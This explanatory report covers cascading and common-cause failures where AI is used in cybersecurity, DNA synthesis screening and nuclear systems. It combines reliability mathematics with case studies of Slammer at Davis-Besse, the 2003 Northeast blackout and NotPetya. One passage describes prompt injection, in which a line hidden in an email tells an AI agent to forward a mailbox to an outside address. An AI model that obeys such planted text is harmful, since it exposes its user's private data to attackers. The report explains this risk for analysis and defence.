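# Cascading failures when AI is built into cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear systems

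## What is a cascading failure, and how could AI be part of one?

In a cascading failure, the breakdown of one part of a system causes other parts to break down in turn. Power grids are the textbook example. When a transmission line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, some of those overload and fail too, and the blackout grows. Engineers also use the term for computer networks, and economists use it for banks.

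Defenders of computer networks, companies that make DNA to order, and operators of nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants have begun to adopt AI, some of it from the same few suppliers. A fault in an AI component might therefore affect several of these fields at once, or start in one and spread to another. No publicly known incident has affected all three in this way. There is a long record of failures in older technology, a growing number of experiments on AI systems, and a good deal of conjecture.

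### Cascade and common cause

Suppose a hospital and a water plant in the same town run their equipment on the same control software, and a faulty update crashes it in both buildings at the same time. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail from one shared cause without any of them causing the others to fail. The software is a shared dependency, meaning a component, supplier, dataset or service that several otherwise separate systems rely on.

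Now suppose that only the water plant uses the software. The plant stops pumping at nine, the hospital's tanks run dry by early afternoon, and the surgeons cancel their operations. This time the failure has cascaded from the plant to the hospital, which had no fault of its own but depended on the plant for water.

Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, use a common division of dependencies into four types. Physical dependencies carry goods such as power or water, cyber dependencies carry data, geographic dependencies arise because two sites are close together, and "logical" dependencies cover the rest, mostly decisions about staff and money. They also separate direct from indirect dependence. For example, if an electrical substation powers the pumps that supply a hospital's water, the hospital depends indirectly on that substation. Even if the hospital has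 its own generators and stored fuel, it can run out of water when the pumps lose power.

An observer who knew only that the hospital and the water plant were both down at two o'clock could not tell whether the plant's failure had caused the hospital's or a shared update had disabled both. Xie, Lundteigen and Liu note in *Common cause failures and cascading failures in technical systems* that both kinds of failure can disable several components at the same time or within a short interval. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and either a cascade or a common cause can produce correlation. A single joint outage may even be a coincidence. To show that a failure cascaded, an investigator needs to find a connection through which it could have spread, and to show that the hospital would have been all right if the water plant had kept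 running. If a shared update disabled both, the hospital would have failed anyway. The order of events is weaker evidence, because the same bad update can reach the hospital an hour after it reached the plant and so look like a cascade.

Common-cause and cascading failures call for different remedies, and engineers use different equations for each. According to *Safety barriers against common cause failure and cascading failure*, barriers against common-cause failure remove whatever affects several components at once, while barriers against cascades interrupt the path along which a failure spreads. The usual barrier against common-cause failure is diversity, which means using differently designed components for the same job so that one flaw is less likely to defeat them all. Engineers rely on segmentation to stop cascades, dividing a system into parts with restricted connections so that a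 failure in one stays there. A large reserve tank would have saved the hospital that ran out of water, but not the one whose own equipment had crashed.

A real event can be both a common-cause failure and a cascade. *Cascading Effects of Common-Cause Failures in Critical Infrastructures* extends an earlier risk model to cover a common-cause event that sets off several cascades, because empirical studies found that common-cause failures can do as much damage as long chains of dependency, or more. In the example, the update would disable the water plant, the hospital and perhaps the telephone exchange at nine, and by evening each of them would be causing problems for others.

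Most of the careful thinking about common causes of failure comes from the nuclear power industry, which relies heavily on backups. A spare pump is little help if it has the same flaw that stopped the main pump. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Intersystem Common-Cause Failure Events* (2020) warns that common-cause failures can significantly affect the availability of a plant's safety systems, and covers those that span more than one system. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note from the journal *Nuclear Safety*, found no standard definition of the term. Guidance from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes components that have only degraded, or that have a deficiency that would have made them fail if they had been needed. This broad definition suits software rather well, because two organisations can share a flaw for years before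 anything triggers it and causes an outage.

### Why some failures spread

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, developed the best-known theory of why some breakdowns spread and others don't. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recalled that the theory began with a 1979 request for a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His book *Normal Accidents* followed in 1984.

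The theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the potential for its parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. Tight coupling means that a disturbance passes quickly from one part to another, with little slack or time to intervene. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of each. In a complex system, parts are close together, one component serves several others, feedback loops are common, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and the only substitutes available are those that designers built in.

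A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled, but when part of it fails, anyone can understand what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a teacher falls ill, another takes the class, and a bad decision can wait a term to be corrected. Perrow worried about systems with both properties, where two or more small failures can combine in a way that defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators. The tight coupling then spreads the effects through the system before anyone has worked out what is happening. He called this a system accident, or a normal accident. It is "normal" because the possibility is built into the design, even though the event may be very rare.

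Perrow's model case was the accident at Three Mile Island, where four things failed. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The staff could have handled any one of these failures easily, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted, and by Perrow's account all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident.

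Perrow concluded that if such a system could kill hundreds of people at once, society should abandon it, scale it back or redesign it with simpler interactions and looser connections. In the 2012 essay, he favoured networks of modules, in which one module's failure does not bring down the next.

Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and other researchers gave the main reply to Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations. They found very few accidents on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, even though all of these seemed complex and tightly coupled. They credited leaders who treated safety and performance as joint goals, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and plentiful backups. If they were right, good organisation could overcome the dangers that Perrow had traced to structure.

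*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) criticizes both Perrow and the reliability researchers. It argues that the reliability researchers' examples do not meet Perrow's conditions. Air traffic control, for example, is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it by splitting the sky into sectors with limited handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The paper also argues that Perrow was too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Redundancy can backfire, as it did in 1966 when a piece of zirconium, fitted inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke loose and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard altogether, simplify a design or loosen its connections.

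This criticism seems largely right, though it weakens Perrow's fatalism more than his diagnosis. The air traffic case is evidence that coupling matters and that people can reduce it. Perrow's later writing also narrows the theory by counting an accident as normal only if everyone tried hard to be safe. Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima fail that test because managers had ignored warnings or cut corners. Most disasters, then, are preventable. Not every serious failure becomes a disaster, either. Perrow cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal, where thousands died. The other conditions for a disaster, such as an unwarned population living nearby, were not all present in any of the 17.

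Connections between systems can also protect them. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* reports that, in physics-based grid models, connecting power and communication networks more closely lowered vulnerability in all but the most extreme case, where a communication failure immediately causes a grid failure.

### The three domains

Perrow's chart of systems included nuclear plants, nuclear weapons accidents, military early warning and DNA, and his encyclopedia entry adds genetic engineering and software failures as newer candidates. Together, these nearly cover the fields in this report.

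Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data. It includes the software that monitors networks for intruders, the tools that find and repair flaws, and the teams that respond to attacks. Unlike the other two fields, it is also a service that organisations in every field need, since DNA companies and nuclear operators have networks to defend too.

Biosecurity measures keep dangerous pathogens and toxins from people who might misuse them, and catch outbreaks early. These measures include laboratory rules, disease surveillance and the refusal of AI chatbots to help with weapons. A central measure is synthesis screening, in which DNA and RNA suppliers check what a customer orders and who the customer is, to stop dangerous orders.

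"Nuclear" here covers both civilian power plants and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is the sensors, links, procedures and people through which nuclear forces are warned and directed. Aplant has a condition that its designers can treat as safe, shut down with the fuel kept cool, and automatic systems exist to bring it there without waiting for a human decision. NC3 has no equivalent safe state. Its designers want the weapons never to fire without a valid order and always to fire with one, and a change that helps with one aim can hurt the other. Its safeguards also depend more on people: several officers must agree, codes must match, and staff compare one sensor with another before they believe either. A false reading in a plant may at worst cause a needless shutdown, if the protective systems work, whereas in early warning a few people have only minutes to judge it.

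### What AI adds

The shared dependency in the hospital example was control software, but it could also be a foundation model, a large, general-purpose AI model on which many different applications are built. A security company might build an alarm-sorting tool on the same model that a DNA supplier uses for an order-checking tool, without either knowing about the other. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that minor defects in a foundation model can spread to every setting that uses it, so safety failures that look separate may be correlated. It also notes that attacks on one model can work on others with a similar design. In the terms used above, most of these are common-cause failures. They become a cascade only when one of the affected systems goes on to damage another. Kolt and his co-authors expect that danger to grow with the number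 of connections between an AI system and its surroundings. The danger is probably lower for AI that runs in a closed environment.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar conditional claim about institutions that share models or decision pipelines. It also cautions that a failure has to start, spread and get past whatever should have stopped it, and that evidence for one of these steps does not automatically support the others.

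How an AI component passes on its errors depends on its job. Some components give a person a summary, score or recommendation, and the person decides what to do. A security analyst may use one to judge whether an alarm is a real intrusion, and a warning officer may use one to make sense of several sensors at once. The person can stop an error from spreading, but only if they check the output. Short deadlines weaken this check, and so does automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If people accept every recommendation, the component has much the same effect as one that makes the decisions itself.

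Other components are filters that block some emails, DNA orders or sensor readings and let others through. Their errors are harder to notice. People downstream rarely recheck what a filter has passed, because it was installed to spare them that work, and a dangerous order that gets through looks like any other. Too many false alarms also cause harm by delaying legitimate business and wearing out the staff who review them. If several suppliers rely on the same filter, an order that gets past one may get past them all, so a second supplier's check adds much less protection than it appears to.

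A component that acts changes something directly, for instance by cutting a computer off from the network or adjusting a valve. Its error has already had an effect by the time somebody notices it. This is tight coupling in Perrow's sense, and it is why so much attention goes to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. An agent may read a report, look something up, then write a script and run it, and an early mistake can affect every later step.

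Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an AI system reads and the system wrongly treats it as an instruction. For example, an attacker might hide a line in an email telling the agent to forward the mailbox to an outside address, and an agent with the right permissions may do it. The same attack can work on advisers and filters, but there it produces a bad summary or a wrongly approved item, which somebody may still catch.

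Dulac and colleagues observe that accidents can also come from parts that work as designed but interact unsafely. One company's security agent might correctly cut off a server that is behaving oddly, while another company's screening tool correctly stops taking orders because it has lost contact with that server. Many products also combine these jobs. A security tool may score an alarm, then discard it if the score is low and isolate the machine if it is high, so a wrong score can take effect before anyone has checked it.

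## What do the mathematical models say about shared faults and cascades?

The equations for common-cause failure come mainly from the nuclear industry, and those for cascades from blackout research and statistical physics. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but each equation requires one or two measured values.

### Backups that share a fault

Suppose a cooling system has two identical pumps, and either can do the job alone. The probability that a pump fails when it is needed, Q, is 0.001. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail is Q × Q, or one in a million.

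The beta-factor model, a standard tool of nuclear risk assessment, divides a pump's failures into two groups. A share β of them come from causes that disable both pumps at once, such as a design flaw or a botched maintenance procedure. The remaining share, 1 − β, come from causes that affect one pump only. Both pumps can therefore fail because a shared cause strikes, with probability βQ, or because two separate faults happen to coincide, with probability ((1 − β)Q)². To a close approximation,

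P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, β is 0.1. The first term is then 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so the total probability is about one in 10,000. That is about a hundred times the probability for independent pumps, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

With a third identical pump, the chance of three separate faults coinciding is tiny, but a shared fault that disables the first two pumps also disables the third, so the βQ term does not change.

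| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two pumps fail | All of three pumps fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.02 | about 1 in 48,000 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |

If the pumps fail independently, adding a third cuts the risk of system failure by a factor of a thousand. The third pump lowers the risk by less than 1% if 10% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables all of them (β = 0.1). Adding more identical pumps cannot reduce the risk below βQ, where Q is the probability that a single pump fails, so engineers use diverse equipment instead.

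Shared causes matter most when the components are reliable. The two terms in the equation are about equal when β equals Q, so if two pumps each fail once in a thousand times, the risk of both failing doubles when only one in a thousand of those failures is shared. Suppose instead that each of two filters misses one dangerous DNA order in ten, and that a tenth of the misses are shared. About 1.8% of dangerous orders then get past both filters, compared with 1% if the filters were independent. Adding a third filter still helps, lowering the figure to about 1.1%, but three independent filters would have lowered it to 0.1%.

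Values of β for nuclear equipment come from decades of operating records. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe the estimates that Idaho National Laboratory makes for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These use alpha factors, which are a more detailed relative of β. An alpha factor is the probability that a failure event disables exactly a given number of the components in a group. For one type of failure in pairs of motor-driven pumps, an estimated 1.07% of failure events disable both pumps. Each of those events accounts for two pump failures, so β is about 0.02, the value in the middle row of the table. Even with β this small, both pumps fail together about 20 times as often as independent pumps would.

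The estimate also depends on the cause of failure. For the same pumps, it is 1.52% among failures due to design and 3.47% among those due to the environment, such as heat, vibration or debris. It also varies by component. The laboratory's starting estimates for strainers were two to three times the generic ones, while those for pumps and generators were 40–70% lower than the generic ones. A β measured on pumps is therefore a poor guide to the β for strainers, and a worse one to the β for software.

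The beta-factor model exaggerates the effect of shared causes by assuming that each one disables the whole group. A real shared cause may disable only two pumps out of three, so a third pump is worth somewhat more in practice than the table suggests. The alpha-factor model accounts for this by treating partial and total failures separately.

### Failures that cause more failures

In the beta-factor model, no pump's failure ever causes another's. For cascades, engineers often use a branching process, a piece of mathematics first applied to family trees. It begins with one failure. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The first failure leads to R more on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. The expected total, counting the first, is

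1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), provided that R is below 1.

The expected total number of failures is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. A small change in R therefore changes the total far more when R is near 1 than when it is low. An operator who sees only short cascades may have little idea how close the system is to producing a long one.

At R = 1 the sum grows without limit. Each failure causes one more on average, and the sizes of cascades follow a power law, so most are small but a few are enormous. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) describes how this arises in a simple blackout model by the engineer Ian Dobson and colleagues, in which each line that fails adds the same small load to every surviving line. On a very large grid, the number of failures follows the same distribution as in a branching process, and the power law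 appears at R = 1. Above 1, a cascade can continue until nothing is left to fail, but some cascades stop earlier. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of random events, about 42% of cascades die out by themselves at R = 1.5.

Power companies have kept good enough records for researchers to estimate R on a real grid. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) used 14 years of data from a large North American utility, with 10,942 automatic line outages. The researchers counted outages less than an hour apart as one cascade, and within a cascade they started a new generation after any gap of more than a minute. This gave 6,687 cascades, of which 84% went no further than the initial outages. Dividing the number of later outages by the number of outages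 that could have caused them gave an R of 0.28. By the formula, each initial outage led to about 1.4 outages on average, counting itself.

That average can make cascades seem harmless because it doesn't show the rare large ones. Only 0.2% of cascades began with more than five outages, but 2.7% had more than five by the end.

The same records contain signs of shared causes. About 8% of the cascades began with two outages at almost the same moment. If lines had failed independently, the figure would have been 0.2% at most. More than half of these pairs involved adjacent lines, and Dobson and his co-authors suspect that protective breakers at substations disconnected both lines in response to one fault.

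R was 0.55 in cascades where dispatchers had blamed the weather for at least one outage, and 0.13 in the rest. Some of that 0.55 is probably common-cause failure that the method has recorded as a cascade. The method counts an outage as a consequence of an earlier one if it came soon afterwards, but a storm can knock down a dozen lines in an hour without any of them affecting the others. An earlier analysis put this error at 4–6% of outages across the whole dataset, though the researchers doubt that it stays that small in bad weather. The records alone are not enough to determine how much of the 0.55 is due to this error.

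R also does not measure how fast a cascade spreads. If each generation of failures takes a week, staff can make repairs before the next one and lower R for the rest of the cascade, but they cannot if each takes seconds. Perrow's tight coupling shortens the generations, which also removes a chance to lower R.

### Two networks that depend on each other

A branching process with a fixed R does not account for how components are connected, which one failed or how much of the system still works. Physicists who study networks have tried to include these details. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it.

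The two networks, A and B, each have an average of k internal links per node. In the simplest version, these links are random, and each node in A and its one partner in B depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to its own network's main cluster, or core. At the start, some nodes fail at random and a fraction p survive.

In a single random network, following the links outward from a surviving node is a branching process. Each node leads on average to pk other survivors, where p is the fraction of nodes that survive and k is the average number of links per node. A large core exists only if pk is greater than 1, so the threshold is p = 1/k. With four links per node, the threshold is 25%, so the network can lose almost three-quarters of its nodes at random and still keep a core. The core shrinks smoothly towards zero as p falls to the threshold.

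Buldyrev and his co-authors calculated that two dependent networks collapse if the fraction of nodes surviving the initial damage falls below 2.4554/k, where k is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, that threshold is about 61%, so losing about 39% of nodes is enough to collapse the pair. The share of nodes still working after the cascade drops from about 31% at the threshold to zero just below it. A single network with the same initial damage would keep about 54% of its original nodes in its core.

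Their equations also give the collapse round by round. Suppose k = 4 again and 60% of the nodes initially survive, slightly below the threshold. After the first round, 53% of A's nodes still belong to its core. The others stop working, and so do their partners in B. That breaks off pieces of B, whose partners in A fail in turn, and after the second round only 43% are working. The next three rounds leave 39%, 36% and 34%. The losses shrink to 1.4% of the nodes by the eighth round, then grow again. The working share is 18% after round 13, 11% after round 14 and zero after round 15.

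The reason is that R changes during the cascade. While most nodes have several links, losing one node seldom cuts off others. As both networks thin out, more of the surviving nodes depend on a single link, so each loss disconnects more of them. In the worked case, the loss in round four is 0.63 times the loss in the round before. This ratio reaches 0.96 in round eight and 1.03 in round nine, and from then on the losses grow each round. If slightly more than 61% of nodes had survived the initial damage, the ratio would have stayed below 1 and the cascade would have stopped with about a third of the nodes working. The collapse is abrupt because there is no stable outcome between that and total failure.

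*Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (2012) identifies this climb towards 1 as the source of the long plateau before the collapse. *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* (2024) adds some laboratory evidence from two coupled superconducting networks, in which a segment that stopped superconducting could make a segment of the other network stop too. The average number of further changes per change was below 1 on one side of the abrupt transition and above 1 on the other. Small networks changed gradually, and only large ones changed abruptly. *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026) calls the evolution of the microscopic processes behind abrupt transitions "not fully understood".

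A single network with a few highly connected nodes, or hubs, withstands random failures well because most such failures hit minor nodes. When two networks depend on each other, a hub also fails if its partner in the other network fails, and that partner may be poorly connected. Buldyrev and his co-authors found that among interdependent networks with the same average number of links per node, those with links spread more unevenly were more fragile.

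However, complete one-to-one dependence is an extreme assumption, because real organisations keep backups such as generators, paper procedures and second suppliers. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites a follow-up by Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin whose main result, according to its title, is that reducing the strength of the coupling turns the abrupt transition into a gradual one. Sudden collapse is therefore a feature of strongly dependent networks, and whether real networks are that dependent would have to be measured.

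### How well the network models fit real grids

The model of Buldyrev and his co-authors is purely topological, meaning it considers only which nodes are linked. But when a substation fails in a real power grid, its load doesn't shift only to neighbouring substations. The current redistributes across the whole grid according to the laws of circuits, and it can overload a line some distance away.

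Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared topological measures of damage to a power grid with the size of the blackout in a simulation that calculated power flows and disconnected overloaded lines. They used data on 40 areas of the grid in the eastern United States, plus a standard test network, and removed up to ten nodes at a time, either at random or by targeting the most important ones.

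On average, the measures showed similar trends, and targeted attacks did more damage than random failures by all of them. The measures matched poorly for individual disturbances. Connectivity loss measures how many generators each node can no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size was only 0.21 for random failures and 0.477 across all the simulations, so it accounted for less than a quarter of the overall variation in blackout size. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by under 10% caused very large blackouts. The most dangerous attacks also differed from measure to measure, so a utility that relied on topology alone could protect the wrong substations.

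These tests concerned single grids, so they do not directly refute the result for two dependent networks. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* comes closer to refuting it, finding that tighter coupling between a grid and a communication network usually reduced the risk. It also compared a simple model of topological contagion with a physical model of a grid, and found the grid much more vulnerable than the contagion model implied. Topological models can therefore understate the danger within a grid and overstate the danger of connecting it to another network.

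*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses a "sandpile" model, in which grains of sand stand for load. Each grain lands on a random node. A node that reaches its capacity topples and sends one grain to each of its neighbours, which may absorb it or topple too.

In simulations of two networks of 2,000 nodes each, researchers varied the share of nodes linked to the other network. As this share rose from near zero to about 7.5%, the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of a given network fell by about 70%, but beyond that point it rose again. In an isolated network of this kind, each toppling causes one more on average, so R is exactly 1. With 7.5% of nodes linked, each toppling causes about 0.98 further topplings in its own network and 0.02 in the other, which usually absorbs the extra load because most cascades are small. With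 too many links, load returns more easily to the network it came from. Each link also adds capacity, so the system carries more load in total, and a large cascade has more load to spread.

Although links between the networks can benefit each one, adding them made the largest cascades across both networks together bigger by a fairly small amount. The two owners may also prefer different numbers of links. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the smaller-capacity network did best with about 5% of its nodes linked to the other, and the larger-capacity network did best with about 30%.

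Brummitt and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about links between networks than Buldyrev and colleagues, largely because they model a different kind of link. Links that share load can protect both sides, while a dependency that a node cannot do without only adds a way to fail. For example, a DNA supplier shares load if it can send its orders to another company for checking when its own screening tool is down, but it has a dependency if its order system stops whenever a remote AI service is unavailable.

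### The missing numbers for AI

For AI, β would be the share of failures that organisations using the same foundation model have in common. R would be the average number of further systems that one AI failure directly disables. The network models also require data on how many organisations depend on a given AI service, and whether they stop working or only slow down without it. There appear to be no published estimates of any of these quantities for AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity or nuclear work. Researchers have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes on tests. These results are relevant to β but not enough to determine it, because a shared mistake causes harm only if it gets past the other checks in both organisations.

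Even the nuclear industry lacks some of the closest equivalents to the figures needed for AI. Its estimates come from records kept separately for each reactor. According to Ma and colleagues, the laboratory is planning a limited study of shared failures between reactors on the same site, where it expects the coupling to be weaker in most cases. It is also exploring whether operating records can yield values for digital control systems. Ma and colleagues use β for the chance that redundant copies of software doing the same job will fail together. When one digital system controls several different machines, they recommend that analysts include the dependency explicitly in their model of the plant instead of using β. The same distinction applies to AI. An agent that manages both a laboratory's network and its door locks is an example of the second case, because its failure affects both.

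Collecting the data for AI would be slow. Common-cause events in US reactors fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. This is good for safety, but it leaves the laboratory with less data for its estimates. Pumps stay much the same for years, but an AI supplier may replace its model several times in a year, so a β estimated for one version may not hold for the next.

Estimating R would require more than a list of outages, because start times alone are not enough to distinguish a cascade from a shared cause, as was true of the storms in the grid data.

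## How have technical failures spread between sectors in the past?

A thorough investigation can often tell a cascade from a shared cause by tracing the failure's path. Four failures between 2003 and 2024 are documented well enough to do this. None depended on modern AI. Three reached nuclear sites, and one of those also disrupted vaccine production. The fourth began in security software.

### Slammer at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, January 2003

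Slammer was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. It exploited a flaw in SQL Server 2000, a Microsoft database program. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2003), explained in a notice to plant operators that an infected server sent small packets of data to randomly chosen internet addresses. Any vulnerable server that received one became infected and started doing the same. Microsoft had released a patch in July 2002, six months before the worm appeared.

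The Slammer worm reached the network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had a firewall around its corporate network that blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used. But a consultant who supplied software to FirstEnergy had a dedicated line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall, and a server at the consultant's company was infected. The worm spread over that line into the corporate network, and from there into the plant's network, since no firewall separated the two.

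Inside the plant, the worm generated so much traffic that computers could not communicate with one another. They began to slow down on the morning of 25 January. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows readings such as pressure and temperature during an accident, and they did not get it back for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was out for just over six hours. The infection was easy to clear because the worm existed only in the server's memory. Staff shut the server down to remove it, then installed the patch before reconnecting.

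Nobody was in danger. CBS News reported that the reactor had been out of service since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap of its vessel. The display also had an analog backup that kept working, according to HITBSecNews' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). The systems that control and protect the reactor were unaffected. A worm cannot enter through a connection that only sends data, and OODA Loop (2003) quoted the NRC's explanation that its rules require safety-related systems either to be isolated or to have only connections of this kind.

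Representative Edward Markey (2003) questioned the NRC's claim that losing the safety display did not affect safety. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, he pointed out that the display was introduced because of the Three Mile Island accident. He wrote that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants", and asked what would have happened if the reactor had been running.

He had a point about the display, because operators of a running reactor would have had less information for almost five hours, and a second fault during that time would have been harder to diagnose. His objection is weaker for the protection systems. Their isolation did not depend on the reactor being shut down, so it should have held in a running plant too.

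In February 2002 the NRC had warned plants about outside connections that bypassed their defences, like the one that let the worm in. FirstEnergy's information technology staff handled the warning but did not tell the engineers who ran the plant's computers, and those engineers had not heard about Microsoft's patch either. After the infection, the company put a firewall between the plant and corporate networks, began to document every outside connection, and gave the plant's computer engineers a process for reviewing and installing patches.

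### The Northeast blackout, August 2003

Less than seven months later, FirstEnergy was at the centre of a far larger failure. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) divides that afternoon into seven phases. The first few were slow enough that people could have intervened.

The computer failures at FirstEnergy began at 14:14, when the alarm software in its control room stopped working. The operators' screens did not show the failure. The operators were used to hearing an alarm when something went wrong on the grid, so they took the silence to mean that all was well.

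The company lost three major transmission lines between 15:05 and 15:57. At 15:39, the lower-voltage network in northern Ohio also began to collapse under the extra load. The operators were getting worried phone calls, but they had no clear picture of their own system. "Our computer is giving us fits, too," one of them said, according to a transcript that Markey later quoted.

Another major line, between Sammis and Star in Ohio, disconnected at 16:05:57, an hour after the first. The cascade then moved too fast for anyone to manage by telephone. It spread through Ohio and Michigan and into Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. At 16:10:45, less than five minutes after the Sammis-Star line disconnected, the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid.

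The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people, across eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The task force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada lost a net 18.9 million working hours. Nuclear plants in both countries also shut down, which removed a large source of power from a grid already short of it.

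The disconnections that spread the blackout eventually contained it, because by 16:12 they had split the affected region into electrical islands, areas with no working connection to their neighbours. A disturbance cannot cross between islands. An island can keep supplying power if its generators' output roughly matches demand, and automatic equipment can help by cutting off some customers when the frequency or voltage drops.

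Because of the alarm failure, operators lost most of an hour in which they could have reduced the load on the lines that were still working. That would have lowered R, but they did not know they needed to do it. The alarm failure did not itself bring down any lines. The task force told the leaders of both countries that the blackout could have been prevented. The abstract on Researchclopedia lists four groups of causes: inadequate awareness of the situation, poor understanding of the system, poor tree trimming, and weak diagnostic support from the organisations that coordinate the regional grid.

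Another worm, Blaster, was spreading that same week, and Markey asked the NRC whether it had played a part. The suspicion was reasonable given the timing, the operators' complaints about their computers, and the worm that had already got into one of FirstEnergy's plants that year. The NRC replied that it had no information that Blaster or any other security flaw was responsible. The task force's four groups of causes do not include a worm, and nobody showed how Blaster could have contributed.

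### NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya comes closest to a precedent for a failure across all three fields in this report. This malicious software spread through a program for filing taxes and disrupted a nuclear site and a vaccine manufacturer on the same day.

Companies that did business in Ukraine used a program called M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the government. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, on whether the drug company Merck could claim its losses from its insurers, gives the most detailed official account of how intruders compromised the program. By mid-April 2017, they had gained access to M.E.Doc's source code and to the system that distributed its updates. They added a backdoor, a hidden means of access, to the updates. Merck's server in Ukraine checked for new versions automatically,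 as it was supposed to, and downloaded the altered one. Undetected by antivirus tools, the intruders could then explore customers' networks and send them commands disguised as routine update checks.

NotPetya struck on 27 June. It encrypted the data on each machine, left the machine unusable and displayed a ransom demand. At Merck it infected about 10,000 machines in the first 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and eventually more than 40,000. No security team could have decided what to disconnect in that time, so only barriers already in place could have helped.

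The malware reached at least 64 countries. A consultancy hired by Merck's insurers concluded with high confidence that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely responsible. Merck and the insurers disputed this point, and the courts decided the case without resolving it. If the consultancy was right, the attack also hurt the attackers' own side, since the victims included Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer.

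At Merck, factories and important computer systems went offline, which disrupted manufacturing, research and sales. The company put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. Lost sales were a fairly small part of that, at about $260 million for 2017 (Merck, 2018).

The production shutdown also affected a public vaccine stockpile. In the third quarter of 2017, Merck borrowed doses of Gardasil 9, its vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancers, from a stockpile of children's vaccines held by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The company attributed the borrowing partly to the shutdown and partly to higher demand than it had planned for. According to Merck (2017), the borrowing reduced its sales for the quarter by about $240 million. By the end of the year,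 it had replaced some of the doses.

The stockpile gave Merck months to recover before the stopped factory could cause a vaccine shortage, just as a large reserve tank would have given the hospital in the earlier example more time. A product with no stockpile, or one suddenly needed in an epidemic, would have had less protection. The link to biosecurity is also fairly loose, since NotPetya interrupted the supply of a routine vaccine but there is no sign that it weakened any safeguard against dangerous pathogens.

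At Chernobyl, where the last working reactor had closed in 2000, staff checked people entering and leaving the exclusion zone by hand because Windows computers were temporarily out of use. A representative of the agency that runs the zone told Reuters, in a report published by Ynetnews, that all other monitoring was running normally. Early reports were more alarming. The agency had announced that staff were monitoring radiation at the industrial site by hand, and a spokeswoman had described people going out with hand-held meters.

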